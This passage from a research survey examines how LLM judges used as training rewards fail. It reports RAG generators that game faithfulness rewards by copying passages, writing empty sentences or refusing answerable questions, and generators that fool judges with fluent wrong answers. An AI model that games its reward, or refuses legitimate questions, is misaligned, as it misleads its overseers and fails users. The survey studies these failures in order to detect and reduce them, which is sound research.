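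Some of these judges learned to output a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha. They then used the judges' scores as the reward in GRPO to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

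Fine-tuning greatly improved agreement. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning went from 41.7 to 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The fine-tuned judges differed only slightly in agreement, but the results of training with them differed much more.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
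| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, imitating short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the level with long reasoning |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

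The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning did, but models trained with it got much higher gold scores. With rubrics, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the collapse still happened. In nearly all runs, the judge used in training eventually gave the trained models close to the maximum score of 9, so the collapse couldn't be detected from the reward either.

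The agreement scores came from answers by a pool of other models, so they didn't cover the unusual answers that appeared after hundreds of training steps. The judges' size and use of reasoning had more predictable effects. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, also led to a decline, but a milder one than its counterpart without reasoning.

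When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that models trained with reasoning judges had earned their rising gold scores partly by fooling the gold judge too. This suggests another explanation for why imitation mattered. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its errors, so answers that fool one tend to fool the other. Judges trained without imitation would then have made different errors, which the gold judge could catch. The study doesn't separate this effect from a real improvement in judging.

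In any experiment with a gold model, if the generator can fool both the gold model and the judge used in training, a rising gold score no longer shows that its answers are getting better. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate the reward model.

### When benchmark scores do predict results

Benchmark scores are most useful for choosing a judge for best-of-$n$. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, where the models had to pick the one good answer out of four in most categories. They also had each model choose the best of 16 answers on seven other test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tests. The factual part of the benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can spot hallucinations, was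 the best predictor.

The results for reinforcement learning were less clear. Malik and colleagues trained one model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

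Their experiment may also understate the differences between reward models. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward model whose run peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one whose run improved steadily. A developer without a reliable outside measure wouldn't know which checkpoint to keep.

The contrast with best-of-16 makes sense because an error found in 0.1% of answers can appear in at most 1.6% of the answers a judge picks from sets of 16. The chosen answers also come from the starting model, whose answers probably resemble those in the benchmark more than a heavily trained model's do.

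Other studies differ on how well accuracy predicts training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how close the trained model came to the best achievable result. The correlation weakened when the benchmark's prompts differed from those used afterwards. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and had the public vote on their answers. Accuracy at picking the answer that people preferred was the best predictor of these votes. A reward model's performance on its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did, which fits the idea that training steers models towards a reward model's weak spots. Among the top reward models, however, scores on an older benchmark, the original RewardBench,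 correlated negatively with the votes.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* that their judge scored 92.7 on the original RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o, and that its labels also gave better results in DPO. But this is a single comparison, on a model that only the researchers had access to. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on criteria tailored to individual users and reports a higher correlation with both best-of-$n$ and PPO results than other benchmarks, which suggests that a benchmark is more informative when it applies the criterion that matters in use.

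A judge's reasons may predict how it fares in training better than its labels do. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The model improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro classed 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices as resting on an unsound reason, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

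Lai and colleagues then counted a judgment as correct only if both the label and the reason were sound, and compared this stricter score with ordinary accuracy as a predictor of training results. The first row of the table gives their correlations over the three benchmarks. The second row is calculated from their published scores for the six judges other than RRM-32B.

| Judges included | Correlation of accuracy with training results | Correlation of the stricter score with training results |
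|---|---|---|
| All | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| All except RRM-32B | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

The stricter score remains the better predictor, but ordinary accuracy looks poor mainly because of one judge. Six judges are too few to measure either correlation precisely, and all six are versions of two Qwen3 models. Still, a developer most needs to foresee a collapse like that judge's, and accuracy did not predict it.

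A similar test for a faithfulness judge would check whether it identifies the right unsupported detail. A judge that rejects sentence 3 of the leap-year answer because the passages don't mention Caesar should hold up better in training than one that rejects it for its length. The two judges would have the same accuracy on a benchmark where long sentences are usually unsupported.

None of these studies trained a RAG generator on faithfulness labels, so their correlations don't directly apply to that kind of training. A developer can get more relevant evidence by adapting a test from Frick and colleagues, who had reward models choose from up to 32 answers and plotted the quality of their choices. On one set of coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers when they had more options. For a faithfulness judge, the generator would write 32 answers to each of a few hundred questions,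 and people would label the faithfulness of the answers the judge picks from groups of 1, 8 and 32. If 1% of answers contain an error and the judge always prefers those answers, the error would appear in about 28% of its picks from groups of 32. Ties in the judge's scores would make such an error harder to find, and the test would still miss errors that arise only after long training. People would also have to rate whether each answer is useful, or the test could not reveal a criterion failure.

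## What do RAG models learn when a faithfulness judge rewards them?

In experiments by Pham and colleagues, RAG models trained to raise their share of supported sentences learned to avoid writing anything that might fail the check. Some copied from the passages, and others wrote less, wrote sentences with almost no content, or refused to answer. These shortcuts raise the score even if the judge labels every sentence correctly, so they are criterion failures.

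### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are copied; otherwise it counts as self-written. Sentence 1 of the leap-year answer is copied in full. Sentence 2 shares the phrase "with 365 days in every year" with passage 1, but those are only 6 of its 17 words, so it counts as self-written.

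Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are self-written. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of each kind that the passages support. The number of supported sentences is then $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences, gives the reward:

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

If copied sentences are supported more often than those the model writes itself, the reward rises with each sentence the model copies instead of writing, even if $s_a$, the reliability of the model's own writing, stays the same.

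The human labels in RAGTruth show how large this effect can be. Across 131,087 sentences, annotators marked errors in 12.2% of the self-written ones and 1.9% of the copied ones, so $s_a$ is 0.878 and $s_c$ is 0.981. An answer with 30% copied sentences would score 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103, or about 90.9%, and one with 70% would score about 95.0%. A model that still copied 30% of its sentences would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 12.2% to 6.3% to gain as much, which is much harder to learn than copying.

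The calculation assumes that both support rates stay fixed, which may not be true in real training. But the same pattern appears in answers the models wrote before training. When four models each answered the same questions eight times, the answers that copied more tended to earn more reward, for every model and every set of questions. GRPO trains models on this kind of comparison. Near-copying is also rewarded, as the reward's checker accepted 91% of the self-written sentences closest in wording to a passage, compared with 75% of the least similar.

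### Copying in earlier work on summaries

Summarization researchers found this problem before anyone trained RAG models on faithfulness. *FEQA* (2020) noted that systems that copy whole sentences are largely faithful, while models that write their own summaries have trouble staying faithful. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) varied the amount of copying within a single model. People judged 94.8% of its news summaries consistent with the article when a rule favoured long copied phrases, but only 76.7% when a rule penalised them heavily.

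A method meant to improve faithfulness may therefore just increase copying. To test this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, trained control models that differed only in how much their training summaries copied. On news headlines, the control that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators rated its output 72% faithful. The control that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and annotators rated its output 89% faithful. Two published methods for improving faithfulness beat an ordinary model, but they didn't consistently beat controls that copied as much. A third method, which chose the least copied headline that a checker accepted, was slightly more faithful than the ordinary model while copying less.

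Some older checkers also scored copied text higher than they should have. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two checkers' scores with human ratings and with the average length of copied phrases. Scores from one checker, DAE, had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with copied length. Among systems that were faithful without much copying, DAE ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Using a judge like this adds a labelling failure to the criterion failure.

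But training on a faithfulness reward doesn't always lead to copying. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded models for one-sentence news summaries that a checker found supported by the article, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. For their largest model, the share of summaries that human raters found fully supported rose from 27% to 57%, with little increase in the length of copied phrases. The summaries became about 18% shorter, but raters also found them more relevant and concise.

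Part of the gain came from including less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the checker's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced one with something broader in 13. For example, astronauts "landed in Florida" in an early summary but "returned to Earth" in a later one. The smallest model cut much more detail and wrote summaries half as long as the reference ones.

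### Training RAG models on the judge's score

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from RAGTruth and ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. They prompted the model to answer in its own words, use only the passages, and say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small checker, labeled as supported.

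The table shows the results on ASQA. A sentence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers, such as names and dates, that appear in the model's answer. All columns except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
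|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched on copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got much worse. The model copied nearly three quarters of its words, cut its answers from 74 words to 14, and gave far fewer of the expected facts. After training, 81% of its answers contained no self-written sentence at all, up from 15%. (The copying column counts words, so it can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula, which counts sentences.)

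Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same training. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8%, while its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The model had almost stopped copying, so a developer who monitored only copying would have missed the failure.

A KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point, kept the level of copying unchanged, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, arguing that a stronger penalty would shrink the gain in reward along with the shortcut. Results from Roit and colleagues fit that argument. Doubling the penalty weight and making sampling less random kept their summaries almost at the original length, but the share that people found supported rose by only 12 points, compared with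 29 under the weaker penalty.

The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set it just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. The model then copied much less, but it refused to answer 64.5% of the questions, even some that the passages answered. Across all models and test sets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages answered fully or in part.

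DPO changed the model less than plain GRPO did, but it still increased copying. In the last row of the table, copying rose by six points even though the two answers in each training pair had almost equal amounts of copying and differed by at most one sentence in length. This may be because the checker scores wording close to the passages higher, even in sentences that don't count as copied.

A second checker would not have revealed the problem. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which was not used in training, labelled 82.5% of the original model's self-written sentences as supported. That share rose after every kind of training in the table, to 96.1% after plain GRPO and 94.3% with the copy penalty. These labels may well be right, since a model that writes only its safest sentences makes fewer mistakes. But a developer who used the second checker as confirmation would still have chosen a model that copies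 or refuses, so an audit also has to track copying, length and refusals.

### Paying only for what the model writes

GRPO makes the problem worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. On the original models' answers, it would have raised the probability of 72% of the copied sentences it affected and 76% of the self-written sentences that were supported and not empty. It would therefore have reinforced copying almost as often as the writing a developer wants.

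Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores sentences individually. A copied sentence earns nothing. Neither does an empty one, or one whose probability of support, according to the checker, is 0.5 or less. Any other sentence with probability $p$ earns

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5},$$

which rises from 0 at $p = 0.5$ to 1 at $p = 1$. ASC then turns credits into advantages as GRPO does, but it compares all the sentences written for a question instead of whole answers. Every word in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage.

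The next table applies this to the leap-year answer, assuming that the other answers in the group have the same mix of credits.

| Sentence | Probability of support | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length of the year, copied | 0.99 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2. Slip of one day every four years | 0.84 | 0.75 | +0.8 |
| 3. Extra day, with the Caesar clause | 0.08 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4. The year 1900 | 0.93 | 0.90 | +1.2 |

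In the earlier GRPO example, all four sentences had an advantage of +0.3, so training made the Caesar clause more likely. ASC makes that clause less likely, but it does the same to the accurate and useful first sentence because the model copied it.

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of them not used in training. They measured errors in self-written sentences with Gemma-4-31B, a judge that was not used in training and comes from a different model family than the reward's checker. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward is a simpler method that also scores sentences individually but gives credit for any supported sentence, even if it is copied or empty.

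| Training | Self-written sentences with errors | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

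The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the model hardly answers anything. Across all 20 combinations of model and test set, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported self-written sentences by a median of 46%. Models with ASC also copied less than the original model in every combination.

On error rate alone, ASC's advantage is weaker than these figures suggest. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC, for example 14.7% against 16.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three points, or if answers lost more than 15% of their length. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a ten-point limit, it has the lowest in only eight. The stronger argument for ASC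 is that it wrote more supported sentences of its own than the original model in all 20 combinations, without taking any of the shortcuts.

Both tests in ASC seem necessary. When the researchers removed the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. Without the test for empty sentences, the share of empty sentences rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on the hardest test set doubled. There was little sign that models evaded the copying test, which detects only exact matches, by changing just enough words. The share of sentences just below the threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2% after training, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

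### What people found

Two annotators with graduate-level education checked the results without knowing which model wrote each sentence. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions, they labelled one randomly chosen self-written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the version trained with ASC. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's ($p = 0.01$). On the 150 sentences that both annotators labelled, their kappa was 0.65.

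No language model took part in this comparison, so it is the best evidence that ASC makes a model's own sentences more reliable. But it covers only one model and one set of questions, and the published $p$-value implies a true difference of about 2 to 15 points. Human annotators measured a relative reduction of 25%, compared with 38% when Gemma-4-31B was the judge for the same model and questions. The human sample is small enough that the two results could be consistent.

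The annotators also checked Gemma-4-31B on sentences from ASQA and ELI5. It agreed with them on 90.8% of the sentences from models trained with ASC and 85.5% of those from the original models, so there is no sign that it was less accurate on the trained models' sentences. But training never used Gemma's labels, so it didn't directly reward the models for exploiting Gemma's mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show whether Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the judge used to reward the models, remained accurate.

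Raw agreement tends to rise when errors become rarer, so the higher figure also does not show that Gemma became more accurate. The 90.8% covers only ASC's sentences, and Pham and colleagues report no such check for the models that had learned to copy or refuse.

Finally, the annotators compared whole answers drawn from all four models and five test sets. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, with 41 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In comparisons with GRPO with a KL penalty, they preferred ASC's answer 28 times and GRPO's 14 times. Two language models that judged several thousand pairs also rated ASC's answers about equal to the original models' and better than those of GRPO with a KL penalty.

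### When the right answer is a refusal

ASC gives no credit for a refusal labeled unsupported or empty by the checker, so the trained models almost stopped refusing. This is good when the passages contain the answer. For example, one test question is about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and according to the passage, the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery. Qwen3.5-4B refused to answer after GRPO with a KL penalty but answered correctly after ASC.

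However, the original models usually had a good reason to refuse. Gemma judged that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of their 575 refusals. The models trained with ASC answered most of these questions anyway. Only 5.5% of the sentences they wrote themselves contained errors, so they were mostly writing supported sentences that didn't answer the question. In 181 comparisons on such questions, ASC's answer had a win rate of only 32% against the refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals, but they did not test this combination.

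ASC checks whether a sentence says something new and supported, but not whether it is relevant. Even the good answer about California goes on to describe the 30-year payment schedule for jackpots. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case from a model rewarded for correctness, with claims checked by web search. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

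Chen and colleagues tried several rewards on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows averages over six test sets. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of correct claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of correct claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
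| Share of correct claims, plus a bonus for better answers | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding the number of correct claims as well as their share improved both figures but produced the least useful answers, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. The bonus in the last row goes to answers that another language model prefers to a reference answer. It lowered accuracy by less than two points and made the answers better than the original's. A similar bonus might address ASC's relevance problem, but it would add a second judge for the generator to exploit. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, citing the cost.

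### When copying is wanted

For some uses, copying is the best thing a model can do. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers researchers' questions with exact passages from papers, and its prompt forbids paraphrasing. Someone checking the wording of a contract or the dose of a drug may also want the exact text.

Quotations are also easier to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people evaluate seven systems, ranging from ones that only quote to ones that write freely. People found systems up to 200% more useful as they wrote more freely, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a similar trade-off in four commercial products, where more accurate citations went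 with lower perceived usefulness, possibly because some products copied from the pages they cited.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, deliberately train RAG models to copy. They use DPO on answers that reuse much of the passages' wording, after filtering out answers that are irrelevant or read badly. On questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B was 92.8% accurate, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. Copying may help here because it stops the model from replacing what the passage says with what it learned in training. But 241 of the 365 training examples came from the same benchmark as these questions, so familiarity may explain part of the lead.

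This differs from the shortcut partly in the filter for relevance and partly in whether readers know which words are copied. In the quoting systems that Worledge and colleagues studied, quotation marks showed which words came from a source, so a reader only had to check that the quotation wasn't out of context. A model that is told to use its own words but copies to raise its reward gives readers no such signal. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward is enough where users want verbatim quotation. ASC would be a poor choice there because it discourages an accurate quotation as strongly as an invented fact.

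## Do judges still match people on the outputs of trained models?

Training can encourage shortcuts such as copying, and it can also make a judge's labels less accurate. To check whether accuracy has dropped, researchers would have people label outputs from before and after training under the same rules, then compare the judge's error rates on the two sets.

The answer depends on which judge is checked. The reward judge is the most likely to stop matching people, because the generator was trained on its scores, including the mistaken ones. A closely related judge, such as a model trained to imitate the reward judge, probably shares some of those mistakes. A held-out judge from another model family may share few of them, so its agreement with people is weak evidence about the reward judge. Pham and colleagues found that a held-out judge agreed with annotators on 85.5% of sentences from the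 original models and 90.8% of sentences from trained ones. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the reward judge of a RAG generator.

### Reward judges checked against an answer key

The clearest measurement of a judge used as a training reward comes from school maths problems, where an answer key can replace the annotators. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small generators with GRPO against eight judges, in 12 combinations. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on its confidence that the solution was right. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted.

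That share rose in all 12 combinations. The table shows four judges with the smaller generator, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: before training | steps 101–150 | Test problems solved: before training | step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |

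The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. One was correct until its last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less, so testing judges before training has some value. But even the best judge in the table accepted wrong answers about three times as often after 100 training steps.

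A faithfulness judge has an easier task because it can check a claim against the passages instead of solving a problem. Wang's smaller generator also had few legitimate ways to raise its score, since its accuracy didn't clearly improve even when the reward came from the answer key. But a RAG generator can often raise its score just by leaving out unsupported claims.

A judge's false acceptance rate can rise even when it accepts fewer errors. Suppose training cuts unsupported claims from 100 in every 1,000 to 30, and the judge accepts 20 of them before training and 15 afterwards. The false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50% because training has mainly removed the errors that the judge catches. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, saw this pattern in most of their runs with one safety judge, although another model supplied the reference labels and people checked only outputs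 from the last 50 steps. Wang's results are more worrying because wrong answers to the test problems hardly became less common.

### CRAFT: a RAG reward judge checked after training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, did have people check the reward judge of a RAG generator, but only after training. Their method, CRAFT, trains Qwen2.5 models on questions that require combining facts from several documents, with irrelevant documents mixed in. The generator writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and a short answer. GRPO then maximises

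$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{citations}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \tfrac{1}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

A program computes the first three terms, each between 0 and 1, from the output's format, the list of relevant documents and the answer key. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, supplies the last term from four yes-or-no checks: whether the reasoning follows the plan ($c_1$), whether it cites only the listed documents ($c_2$), whether the answer follows from it ($c_3$) and whether the cited documents support its claims ($c_4$). Only $c_4$ tests faithfulness in the sense used for RAG answers, and it contributes at most a sixteenth of the maximum reward.

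The reward judge did not hurt accuracy. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter generator on MuSiQue, the hardest of three test sets.

| Training | Exactly correct answers | Outputs the judge called faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 58.5% |
| CRAFT without the judge's term | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1% | 83.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the reward terms that don't need a judge. Across 12 combinations of output format and test set, adding the judge's term raised the exact-match score by an average of 1.75 points and faithfulness by 1.89. Both rose in all 12 combinations, but the 12 come from only four pairs of training runs. The faithfulness gains are also circular, because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result.

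Two annotators applied the same four tests as the judge to 500 MuSiQue outputs from the trained 7-billion-parameter model. The judge agreed with them on 93.0% of labels on average, with a mean kappa of 0.78. On the test of support by the documents, the judge and the annotators passed similar numbers of outputs (400 and 392), but the judge passed 25 of the 108 that the annotators failed, a false acceptance rate of 23%. The rate was higher, 29%, on the test of whether the reasoning cites only the listed documents, which a program could largely check by comparing document numbers.

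A false acceptance rate of 23% would be useful to know before deploying this generator. But nobody labelled the original model's outputs, so we can't tell whether training changed the rate or it was already 23%.

The smallest generator, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed a human check more. After training in two of the simpler formats, it gave no exactly correct answers on any of the three test sets, and its answers shared almost no words with the correct ones. Yet the judge called 84–92% of its outputs faithful, compared with 2–14% before training. In one format, it scored 90.8% for faithfulness on MuSiQue, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's 82.5%. When trained to give only an answer, the small model got 24–37% right, so it could answer some of the questions.

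One possible explanation is that the judge accepted reasoning that the documents don't support, which would be a labelling failure. The other is that the model learned to write supported statements that don't answer the question, which would be a criterion failure. A person reading 50 of these outputs could probably tell which explanation is right, but the human check covered only the largest model.

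### Five factuality methods, reproduced

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checks a judge on outputs from both untrained and trained models. It studies factual correctness rather than faithfulness. The models answer without passages, and a scorer called VeriScore splits long answers into claims and checks each against ten web search results.

The researchers first repeated five published training methods in their original set-ups, and none reproduced in full. Even a gain that did reproduce could be misleading. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average by answering, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. On 500 hard questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from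 2.0% to 5.7%, much as published. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on a common benchmark. The table shows their results for biographies and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions. Precision is the average share of an answer's claims that VeriScore found supported.

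| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method clearly beat the original model, though two scored higher on one measure each. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers shrank from 274 words to 3, which had already happened during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. FactGRPO, Chen and colleagues' method that rewards correct claims, gained 0.017 on an F1 score that excludes irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers raised the number of supported claims needed for full recall from 20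 to 23. They also trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, so their run doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' results.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. For example, one FactGRPO answer scored 0.93 for factuality although it contained a disclaimer of any knowledge about the garden designer Diego Suarez, followed by a description of what garden designers do. It is less clear that training taught the model to add such filler, because excluding irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model.

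### The audit of 300 claims

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models in the table, without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore's labels matched their consensus on 84% of claims (kappa 0.65), while the two researchers agreed with each other on 78% (kappa 0.50).

VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, about as often as the two annotators matched each other. The 84% figure covers only the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones, so it doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

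VeriScore was correct on 97% of the consensus claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This implies it accepted about 4 of the 57 claims the annotators found unsupported and rejected about 28 of the 146 they found supported. Its precision scores are therefore probably too low. Using a judge with these errors as a reward might discourage a generator from including true details that are hard to find on the web, but would seldom reward unsupported ones.

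The audit can't show whether VeriScore is less accurate on the outputs of trained models, because the published agreement figures pool all six models. Separate figures for each model would also have been imprecise, since with about 34 consensus claims per model, an agreement rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Training had also involved little optimisation against VeriScore. It was the reward judge only for FactGRPO, whose reward barely rose during the run, and a held-out judge for the other four methods. Good agreement in these conditions is weak evidence of how well a judge matches people after a generator has optimised against it for thousands of steps.

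Changing the evidence had a larger effect than any training method. When the researchers checked the biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The original model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to above it. Annotators confirmed 76% of the same verifier's acceptances, down from 97%, though some fall is expected when fewer claims have support.

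In RAG, the evidence is the passages given to the generator, so this problem should be smaller. It can still occur if a developer changes the search step between two audits or shows the judge only some of those passages. A change in the score could then come from the evidence rather than from training.

### Other checks of judges used in training

Some studies check the reward judge only before training. *R³* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, compared its reward judge with the majority vote of three annotators on 100 responses from the original model. The judge and the majority agreed on 90 (kappa 0.84), and the paper concludes that the reward is reliable. The judge's one clear failure was sometimes confusing "red pentagon" with "red moon". This rare error hardly matters in a sample of 100, but training can make it common.

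*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to build interactive teaching pages, compared its reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25 on the same scale. The comparison can't show whether this gap grows as one model trains, because the pages came from a small model before reinforcement learning and from a larger model. A constant gap would do no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

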